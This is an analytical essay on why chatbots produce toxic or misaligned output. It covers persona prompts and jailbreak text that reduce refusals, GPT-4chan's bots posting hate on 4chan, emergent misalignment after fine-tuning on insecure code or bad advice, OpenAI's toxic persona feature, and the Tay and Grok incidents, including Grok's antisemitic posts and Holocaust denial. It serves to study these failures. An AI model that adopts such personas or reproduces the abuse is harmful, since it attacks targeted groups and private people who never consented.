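| Qwen-Turbo | About 9.4 | 0.145 |
| Hunyuan-Standard | 1 to 1.3 | 0.075 |

Ernie had by far the largest proportional increase, but its default toxicity in that case was close to zero. A fortyfold increase from 0.005, for example, would give a score of only 0.2. DeepSeek had the largest average increase. Hunyuan was affected least on both measures and refused most often.

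Positive personas such as "a good person" left toxicity close to the default in all four models, while hostile personas raised it. Hostile personas made Qwen and Ernie refuse less often but made DeepSeek and Hunyuan refuse more often, even though toxicity rose in the replies those two models did give.

Liu and colleagues also report that refusals become rarer when the same request is repeated, and they suggest that the safeguards are unstable. But the models had no memory of earlier attempts, so those attempts can't have affected later ones. The study counts a request as refused only if the model refuses every attempt. If the researchers applied that rule here, the refusal rate could only stay level or fall as they added attempts. Two other weaknesses are that Perspective may misjudge Chinese text and that the classifier used to detect refusals was trained only on Qwen's refusals.

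As a possible remedy, the team used a second model to criticise Qwen's answers and prompt it to revise them. On the 1,000 cases with the most toxic answers, the median toxicity score fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.1–0.3. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked the worst results of a random process. They could have measured how much by asking Qwen again without criticism.

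OpenAI's newer models have resisted a related test. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent nine models positive, neutral and hostile requests about 34 identity groups. Adding text of the kind some users write to get around a model's refusals raised the share of hateful replies across the nine models from 13 to 39 percent. GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and GPT-4 Turbo produced no hateful replies in 1,836 attempts each, with or without the added text, while Mistral 7B Instruct produced 1,253.

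Another language model assigned these labels, and when people checked a sample, they found that about a fifth of the replies it had called hateful were not. The zeros are more reliable, at least for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, because people agreed with every label in the sample for those models. However, Becker and colleagues did not reuse the 2023 personas, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS are both small models from August 2025. The results from Becker and colleagues and the Chinese results together suggest that the sixfold figure can't be used to predict how current chatbots behave, since some may be much harder to push into toxic output and others easier.

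### Imitating a kind of speaker

Personas may have these effects because they change whose words the model is predicting, much as CTRL's source labels do. Safety training makes a courteous assistant the most likely speaker, and a persona makes a different speaker more likely.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a courteous speaker and 0.05 to an abusive one. Suppose also that the courteous speaker is toxic 1 percent of the time and the abusive speaker 60 percent. About 4 percent of replies will then be toxic (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6). If a persona swaps the probabilities of the two speakers, the share rises to about 57 percent, although the model has learned nothing new about either speaker.

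Deshpande and colleagues found some support for this account. They asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad" and compared its answers with ChatGPT's toxicity in that role. The correlation was 0.7, so the ratings account for about half of the variance in toxicity. Openly hostile descriptions such as "a horrible person" are bad by definition, so they may have produced much of that correlation if the comparison included them.

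Historical figures are better evidence, because their names contain no instruction to be nasty. In DeepSeek, dictators from the first millennium had the largest effect of any persona category. The 2023 list for this category included Attila the Hun. Almost none of his own words survive, so a model that imitates him must rely on stories about him or on a general idea of a tyrant.

Newer models also seem to give villains a recognisable character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic personas. Their scores for care and fairness were consistently low, even when those for loyalty, authority or purity reached the maximum. The questionnaire doesn't measure toxicity, but the pattern fits imitation of a type of person better than a general loss of restraint. *Beyond Refusal Patterns*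 (2026) reports that other researchers have linked persona traits to particular directions in a model's activations.

### Obeying an instruction

A persona is also an instruction, and developers train chatbots both to follow instructions and to avoid harm. When an operator asks for a hateful character, the model can't fully follow the instruction and avoid harm. Asking for "a hateful person" is nearly the same as directly ordering the model to be hateful, so researchers can't tell from the results for such personas whether the model is imitating a speaker or obeying.

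Harmless personas make it easier to separate the effect of the instruction to stay in a role from the effect of the character. ChatGPT responded to hostile requests 13 percent of the time by default, but 38 percent of the time as "a normal person" and 42 percent as Nelson Mandela, and its toxicity rose by only 0.02 or 0.03. Because these personas are harmless, the higher response rates probably came from the instruction, though some of the increase may consist of refusals in character that the phrase list missed. ChatGPT responded 74 percent of the time as Winston Churchill and 75 percent as Nixon, but its toxicity was 0.23 as Churchill and 0.35 as Nixon. The instruction may have mainly affected whether ChatGPT answered, and the character may have mainly affected how harsh the answer was.

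*Beware of Your Po!* (2025) offers a similar hint, reporting that models fine-tuned to play characters failed to reject harmful requests even in the role of Stephen Hawking.

Instructions can also reduce toxicity. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave models toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity score was 17.7 out of 100 with a neutral system prompt and 13.5 with one that prohibited toxic output. In versions of the models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, the same prohibition lowered the score only from 41.9 to 40.9.

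If models become abusive mainly because they follow instructions, models that follow instructions better should be easier to make abusive. GPT-4 answered all of the requests for insults, compared with 86 percent for GPT-3.5, and had a higher average toxicity (0.478 compared with 0.334). This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have decided that harmless insults were acceptable. The results for DeepSeek and Hunyuan suggest that following instructions is not the whole explanation, because a hostile persona made both models refuse more often.

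### Gaps in safety training

Safety training can cover only some of the situations a chatbot will encounter. If most of its examples show an assistant refusing a plain request, the model may not have learned to refuse while playing a boxer or an emperor. On this account, a persona can bring back toxic output because it puts the model in a context where it has seen few refusals.

The uneven treatment of groups fits this explanation. The Chinese models most often refused requests about sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity or religion, and seldom refused those about age or education. Some of their most toxic output was about groups that few safety guidelines would single out. In the role of "a nasty person", DeepSeek scored 0.92 on younger sisters and 0.86 on middle-school pupils, while Qwen's highest score, 0.72, was for rural people. The low toxicity towards Africans in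 the 2023 study could likewise mean that OpenAI's training covered racism against them especially well.

Models also differ in which prompts make them toxic. On 97 TET prompts that followed a single pattern, ChatGPT 3.5 had an average toxicity score of 58.3 and Orca 2 7B only 25.8, although ChatGPT was much less toxic than Orca 2 on TET as a whole. A difference in the contexts their safety training covered could explain this reversal, but a general difference in its strength can't.

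None of these researchers could examine the safety data, so they could not check whether refusals were scarce where the models failed. Some of the unevenness may be deliberate. A developer might reasonably want its chatbot to refuse an attack on disabled people but still write a rude joke about little sisters. Researchers could test directly whether gaps in the safety data are the cause by training copies of one model on the same number of refusals, varying the share set in role-play, and then trying personas that appear in none of the examples. If they are, the copies trained on more role-play refusals should be harder to turn abusive.

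## How further training brings toxic output back

A persona is part of the prompt x, so it affects a chatbot only while it is in the context. Once the operator deletes the system prompt, the next conversation starts from the default behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them π(y | x), the probability of a reply y after a prompt x. Its effects therefore carry over into every later conversation, including one with no instructions.

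Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can fine-tune it on whatever text they like. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models on company servers, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The company can then inspect the training data, but it can catch harmful data only if the data is recognizably harmful.

### A model trained on 4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open base model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. His dataset contained over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports 3.3 million threads. Li and colleagues later used the same board in their pretraining experiment.

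Kilcher then let bots that ran the model post anonymously on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The posts included racial slurs, and the bots joined in antisemitic threads. Other users were confused at first but soon concluded from the number of posts that a bot was writing them.

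Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company first restricted access and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his team would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the 4chan experiment, according to Fortune (2022). By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere, so the company could not remove every copy the way an operator can delete an abusive system prompt.

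Researchers objected to different parts of the project. The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner had no objection to building and testing such a model, but she objected to giving everyone access, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement against the deployment on 4chan, led by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford. The statement said Kilcher's actions "deserve censure", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

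Kilcher called the project a prank and asked his critics to name a concrete harm that someone couldn't also cause with GPT-2 or plain GPT-J. He had a point, since base models already produce abuse in some contexts. But GPT-4chan produces it far more readily, and The Gradient argues that this saves work for anyone who wants to build a hate-speech bot.

He also claimed that the model was more truthful than GPT-3, because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the test's multiple-choice version. If training makes a model repeat fewer popular misconceptions and answer at random instead, its score will rise towards chance, so the improvement needn't mean that the model learned anything true from 4chan.

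Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 produced more toxic text after further training on toxic documents, and GPT-4chan shows the same effect on a much larger scale. Because GPT-4chan was built on GPT-J, which had no safety training, it isn't evidence that fine-tuning can undo such training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reviews research on safety-trained models, which has found that even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

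### Hostile answers after training on flawed code

Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot hostile even when the training data contains no hostile language. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

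Betley and colleagues measured misalignment by having GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human interests) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

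Two control groups help to explain the result. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, and models fine-tuned on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when it was presented as material for a security course. The insecure code alone isn't enough to cause misalignment, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. In the original data, the assistant gives people insecure code without being asked to and without warning them.

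*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* repeats the comparison with secure code on four model families, including newer ones. These are the average alignment scores on the eight selected questions:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
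| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code did much more damage than fine-tuning on secure code in every model family. In Qwen3, however, secure code accounts for about a third of the drop, so some of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general.

The control that presents the insecure code as material for a security course is less reliable in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on both versions of the code and found 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers with the original version and 4.5 to 8.0 percent with the security-course version, so the harmless framing led, if anything, to more misaligned answers.

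### Misaligned answers and toxic ones

These percentages are rates of misaligned answers, not toxic ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, defines a misaligned answer as one that shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or that promotes illegal or unethical acts. In the study, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for ways to get money quickly. The list contains no rude words, so Perspective would probably give it a low score. A reply that only calls the user an idiot is toxic but may not count as misaligned.

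*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that after GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on a general set of instructions and answers, it produced a death threat and a sexual insult of a kind the original model had not. Toxicity scores also tended to rise after fine-tuning. However, the researchers scored only answers that weren't refusals, and fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses, so part of the rise could come from answers to requests that the original model would have refused.

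### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues showed that training data other than flawed code can also cause misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers to the same questions caused none. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones. A filter for toxic wording would detect little in a plausible but wrong answer about brake fluid.

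To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features:

Activations ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + … + aₙ × dₙ

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each a measures how active that feature is. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features but could use only 64 for each token. This restriction tends to produce features that people can recognise, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text, so the features describe distinctions the model made before any safety training.

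They then compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They steered the original GPT-4o towards each of these features. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of the answers coherent.

The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character. This mainly increased recommendations of illegal acts and did not make answers less accurate. Steering the misaligned copies away from it made them behave better. The feature is named after the texts that activate it. The main tests measured misalignment, so they don't show how much more abusive Perspective would rate the output.

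The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had found the feature by looking for features that became more active in misaligned copies. A test that mixed good and bad training examples is more convincing, and it showed that, at least in this setting, the feature gave an early warning of misaligned answers. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code.

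### Which texts activate the feature

Wang and colleagues searched WebText, GPT-2's training data, for passages that strongly activate the toxic persona feature. Most contained speech by morally questionable characters. One came from an article that printed conversations in which German airmen joked about their attacks in the Second World War, and another from a report on mock awards for sexist remarks. Mendu and colleagues would probably class both as topical pages, because they report offensive speech without endorsing it. A developer who removed only toxic pages would therefore leave some of this material in the training data.

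In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the feature was most active on requests for offensive text and on instructions that give the model a persona to get past its refusals. This suggests that hostile personas and harmful fine-tuning work partly through the same internal representation, even though personas change only the context and fine-tuning changes the weights.

A passage that activates a feature isn't necessarily one the model learned it from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated this question further in four open models and found similar features in all of them. Steering Gemma 3 27B with its strongest feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features.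 Descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and mocking or cynical opinion pieces ranked near the top. Few pornographic pages activated the features, but those that did, such as pages about coercive submission, activated them strongly.

Next they fine-tuned models on the top documents. If such text were enough to create a hostile assistant, the models should have become misaligned. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents, and others based on random documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate:

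| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Top documents, tidied but in their original wording | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| New questions and answers based on top documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| New questions and answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written documents mostly damaged the models, making 73 percent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 percent of Gemma 3's incoherent. The new questions and answers worked better, perhaps because they resemble a chatbot's usual replies or because a language model wrote them. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of their effect to the content of the top documents. That fits the Gemma 3 results, but in Gemma 2 random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as the top ones.

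Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and wrong mathematics written by people. After they excluded models that had become too incoherent, the remaining ones gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models.

These results are consistent with GPT-4chan. Kilcher trained a base model, which learned to continue forum threads as 4chan users do. Emergent misalignment requires a chatbot to change how it behaves as an assistant, and a web page about a villain doesn't show how an assistant behaves.

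The hostile character does seem to come from pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent "evil" and "impolite" behaviour in the activations of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. They prompted the model to continue stories about characters with the trait and characters with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot.

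In that later training, supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of steering towards impoliteness, but the effect of steering towards evil weakened only after DPO. This is another reason to measure rudeness and malice separately.

Together, these findings make it very likely that fine-tuning on bad code or advice draws on characters learned in pretraining, since the new data contains no dictators or bank robberies. It is much less certain which web pages the model learned those characters from. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain models with and without the suspected pages, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

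### Reversing the effect with good data

Training on a small amount of good data can undo much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers (a single ambiguous case) still counted as misaligned. They give the total as 120 examples, though 35 × 4 is 140. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned.

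The repair was incomplete. After 180 steps, some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not returned to their original level on a wider range of tests. The copy given health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the copy given secure code. Good data from another subject seems to stop the misbehaviour from spreading without fully removing the behaviour learned from the bad data, much as DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text.

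Nadaf also found that misalignment was easier to suppress than to remove. He tried three ways of editing it out of a model's weights after the harmful fine-tuning, but the tendency survived all of them. In the clearest case, it took the same amount of steering to bring the misalignment back after the edit as before.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change of character. A malicious or sarcastic speaker is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice strengthens that kind of character in it, which also affects its answers on other topics, such as money and dictators. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

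Nadaf tested this idea against the possibility that misalignment is only a side effect of many small weight changes. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5 14B process identical replies, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The differences in activations gave a set of perpendicular directions, u, each of length 1. During fine-tuning on bad advice he removed them from the activations, h, at every step:

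h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · uᵢ) × uᵢ

Removing the persona directions cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so it may have avoided misalignment because it learned so little. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, so limited learning can't explain that result. This supports the persona explanation, though only in one model.

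*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in 100 different roles, 19 percent of its answers were at one end of the scale or the other. This rose to 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code, so more than half of the increase came from ordinary fine-tuning rather than harmful data. Repeated answers in the same role also became less consistent, by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code.

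A third explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that researchers haven't sufficiently ruled out this kind of forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on harmless text about excrement. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the time, respectively, although neither dataset contained bad advice. They also scored one set of answers in several ways and found that between 3.7 and 12.9 percent were misaligned, depending on which model judged them and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. The threshold rule matters because a judge tends to use only about ten different scores, as Nadaf notes, so many answers can fall exactly on the threshold.

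Forgetting can't explain the results for GPT-4o, however. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to forget. Forgetting also doesn't easily explain why training on bad advice made 17 to 35 percent of answers misaligned in Vetter and colleagues' four models, when good advice on the same subjects never produced more than 0.4 percent. Forgetting is a more serious possibility for Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, since its rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent are no higher than those Gupta and colleagues got by training on odd but harmless text.

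## Public chatbots that turned abusive

Microsoft and xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, have run public chatbots that turned abusive against the companies' stated wishes. In some cases users asked for the abuse, while in others the company's own instructions seem to have caused it. These cases differ from those in which researchers made chatbots abusive on purpose with personas and fine-tuning, and from GPT-4chan, which Kilcher built from posts he knew to be abusive.

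### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine its conversation, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017). Within hours it was repeating racially charged remarks and then writing its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes. Users got it to praise Hitler in less than a day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

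Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" and took Tay offline. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). While testing the bot five days later, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter, where it posted about drugs until the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

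Tay predates the large language models behind today's chatbots, so it is no evidence about safety training. Its users could change both what it learned and what it replied to, and it isn't clear how much of the abuse it had learned and how much it only repeated. A current chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so one person's insults don't carry over into a stranger's conversation. They can still influence a later model if the company trains it on what users write.

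### What happened to Grok in July 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot. Users of X (formerly Twitter) can tag it in a public thread, and it replies with a public post. xAI both develops the model and operates it on X.

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's instructions in May 2025, when the chatbot began to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI said that somebody had modified the system prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

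The July incident lasted about a week, from the first announcement to the apology. The dates below come from NPR, Czopek and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which quotes xAI's statement at length.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" | His post |
| 6 July | xAI tells Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it can substantiate | Published system prompt |
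| 7 July, 11 p.m. Pacific time | A software update brings old instructions back into use | xAI's statement only |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic abuse; xAI removes the line about political incorrectness and stops the text replies | Public posts, published system prompt |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | His post |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and blames the old instructions | Its statement |

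(Fortune (2025) puts the change to the published prompt on Monday 7 July, a day later than the others.)

The abuse on 8 July began after an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently a troll's, insulted children who had died in floods in Texas. Grok said the woman in a screenshot of a video was the writer, tagged an account on X and made an antisemitic remark about the surname. NPR found what seems to be the same video on TikTok, posted in 2021, and the tagged account appears to have had no connection with the woman in it. When several users pointed out the mistake, Grok acknowledged it but continued to make antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation, according to CBS News.

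Other users saw what was happening and pushed Grok further. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other people got it to write violent rape scenes. Engadget reports that in some cases Grok praised Hitler and made Nazi references without prompting.

### What xAI claimed and what outsiders could check

xAI's statement blames three lines in the old instructions. One encouraged Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, these lines made Grok continue whatever hate speech was already in the thread, when it should have refused.

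This explanation is plausible because a thread full of abuse works like the toxic openings in the earlier experiments, and an instruction to match its tone would strengthen the effect. The timing also fits. xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, which, counting from 11 p.m. Pacific time, ends at 3 p.m. the next day, or 6 p.m. on the east coast. Czopek reports that Grok posted a retraction at about that time.

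But nobody outside xAI can confirm which lines were responsible. The company says it found them through "multiple ablations and experiments", which presumably means it removed instructions and checked whether the abuse stopped. Outsiders would need the instructions and the software around them to repeat these tests, and Gruber (2025) points out that the line about bluntness is missing from xAI's published prompt history. The company had promised openness after the May incident, but it didn't publish all the text it later blamed.

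NPR and others pointed instead to the published line about political incorrectness. xAI put that line back a week later, on 15 July, when it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This gives some reason to doubt that the line was enough by itself. But xAI had also rebuilt other parts of the system by then, so the line could have been harmful in combination with something that was no longer in the system.

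The same article describes the best outside test of Grok's prompts. *New York Times* reporters applied the prompts xAI had used on different dates to Grok through its programming interface and asked 41 political questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A version for businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So a few sentences from the operator can shift what Grok writes, which makes xAI's account easier to believe. However, the reporters tested political slant and didn't try to reproduce the abuse.

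xAI's remedy was to remove the old code, restructure the system and publish the new prompt. It then ran into an odd after-effect. When people asked the next model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web and found the jokes about "MechaHitler", a name Grok had used for itself on 8 July. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation and the new instruction, which tells Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. A chatbot that can search the web may thus come across its own earlier abuse as part of its context, even if nobody has trained it on that abuse.

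### Later cases

In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* reports that the post spread widely before the Auschwitz Memorial objected. Grok later posted that the answer was wrong, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. xAI didn't respond to requests for comment, and what triggered the post remains unclear. The post contains no insult or slur, so its toxicity is implicit.

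The trigger is much clearer in a British case from March 2026, when users asked Grok to be "vulgar" about religions and football clubs. It replied with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism, and blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, although inquests had found that the 97 supporters who died were unlawfully killed. Elliott's *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* reports that many of the posts disappeared but that the company announced no new safeguards. Sky News said X was investigating. X and xAI didn't immediately comment, and Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) notes that the agency couldn't immediately verify Sky's video.

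On 10 March 2026 a Swiss pensioner asked Grok, in vulgar and sexual terms, to "roast" the country's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, and shared the result on X. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* calls it sexualised vilification. The post is gone, but Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint. OpenAI's rules let a model roast users who consent by asking for it, but Keller-Sutter had no chance to consent.

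### What the authorities have done

Regulators have acted faster on Grok's images than on its text. Around the start of 2026, many users used Grok to alter photographs so that people, including children, appeared undressed, and most official action since then has concerned those images.

The European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks (Boston 25 News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is contesting the fine in court with the American government's support. By December 2026, the only other company fined under the law was the shopping site Temu, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. The Commission's separate investigation into Grok, opened in January 2026, was still running. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital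 Services Act* that the law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, and that none of its three reports so far mentions Grok.

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom announced on 14 October 2026 that it was now deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also remained concerned about how X handles illegal hate posts in general, even though X had met its targets for reviewing reports of such posts more quickly.

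The French investigation is the main exception to the focus on images. Prosecutors in Paris added the Auschwitz post to an existing investigation of X, and in May 2026 they handed the case to investigating judges. They have asked the judges to place Musk, two xAI companies, X Corp and X's former chief executive under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Experts consulted by the prosecutors believe that safeguards could have prevented the illegal output, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026). This is the prosecution's view, and no court has ruled on it. Musk called the investigation politically motivated in July 2025, before it covered Grok's posts.

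### User, operator or developer

The cases differ in who caused the departure from default behaviour:

| Case | What users did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Fed it abuse in an organised way | Let it learn from their replies |
| Grok, May 2025 | Asked about unrelated subjects | Failed to prevent an employee's change to the system prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Some baited it, others didn't | Told it to match the tone of a thread, by its own account |
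| Grok, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok, March 2026 | Asked for vulgar abuse | Let a model that complied post in public |

The operator caused the May 2025 incident, and users started the one in March 2026. Both contributed in July 2025, when Grok's instructions made it easy to bait and some people baited it. Musk's remark that Grok was too compliant is therefore compatible with xAI's later statement about the instructions, although the remark draws attention to the users and the statement to the company.

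It is harder to tell how much the training contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised by the abuse, because the models behind chatbots first learn from unfiltered online data. That explains why Grok could write abuse but not why it did so on 8 July, since its training data had presumably not changed overnight. Better safety training might have helped Grok resist the bad instructions, but outsiders can't test this without access to that day's version of the model.

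### Who is responsible

Some people argue that when a user coaxes abuse out of a chatbot, the user is responsible, not the chatbot's maker, just as nobody blames a software company for an abusive letter typed in its word processor. Microsoft's first explanation for Tay leaned toward this view, and Musk warned in early 2026 that people who made illegal images with Grok would face consequences.

The comparison with a word processor fits the Swiss case fairly well, since the pensioner picked the target, asked for sexual insults and published them. Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, thinks there is a good chance of prosecuting people who write such prompts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues ‘misogynistic’ Grok*. But Grok wrote the insults, which makes it more like a ghostwriter, who can share the blame with the client for agreeing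 to write something defamatory.

The comparison fails completely for the May 2025 incident, because the person who asked about a baseball player's pay did nothing that could make him the author of a reply about South Africa. It also fails for the unprompted posts in July, though their number isn't known.

People who hold the company responsible also point to the targets of the abuse. The owner of the account that Grok tagged on 8 July may never have used the chatbot, and neither Keller-Sutter nor the Hillsborough families had agreed to any terms of service. The harm therefore reaches beyond the person typing, but this doesn't settle who caused it, because insults that people write without a chatbot can also harm others.

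Scale is a better argument, because a user's prompt affects one thread, while a change to the system prompt affects every reply until somebody reverses it. In July that took 16 hours. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. If both figures are right, there were roughly 30 to 40 million users for each member of the team. The argument would be stronger if anyone knew what share of Grok's replies on 8 July was abusive.

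Blaming anyone also raises a free-speech objection. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, told Swissinfo that freedom of expression covers offensive and shocking statements, especially about politicians. He left open whether Swiss law protects this post. The objection has some force for a crude joke about a minister, but much less for a false accusation against a private person, such as the one Grok made on 8 July.

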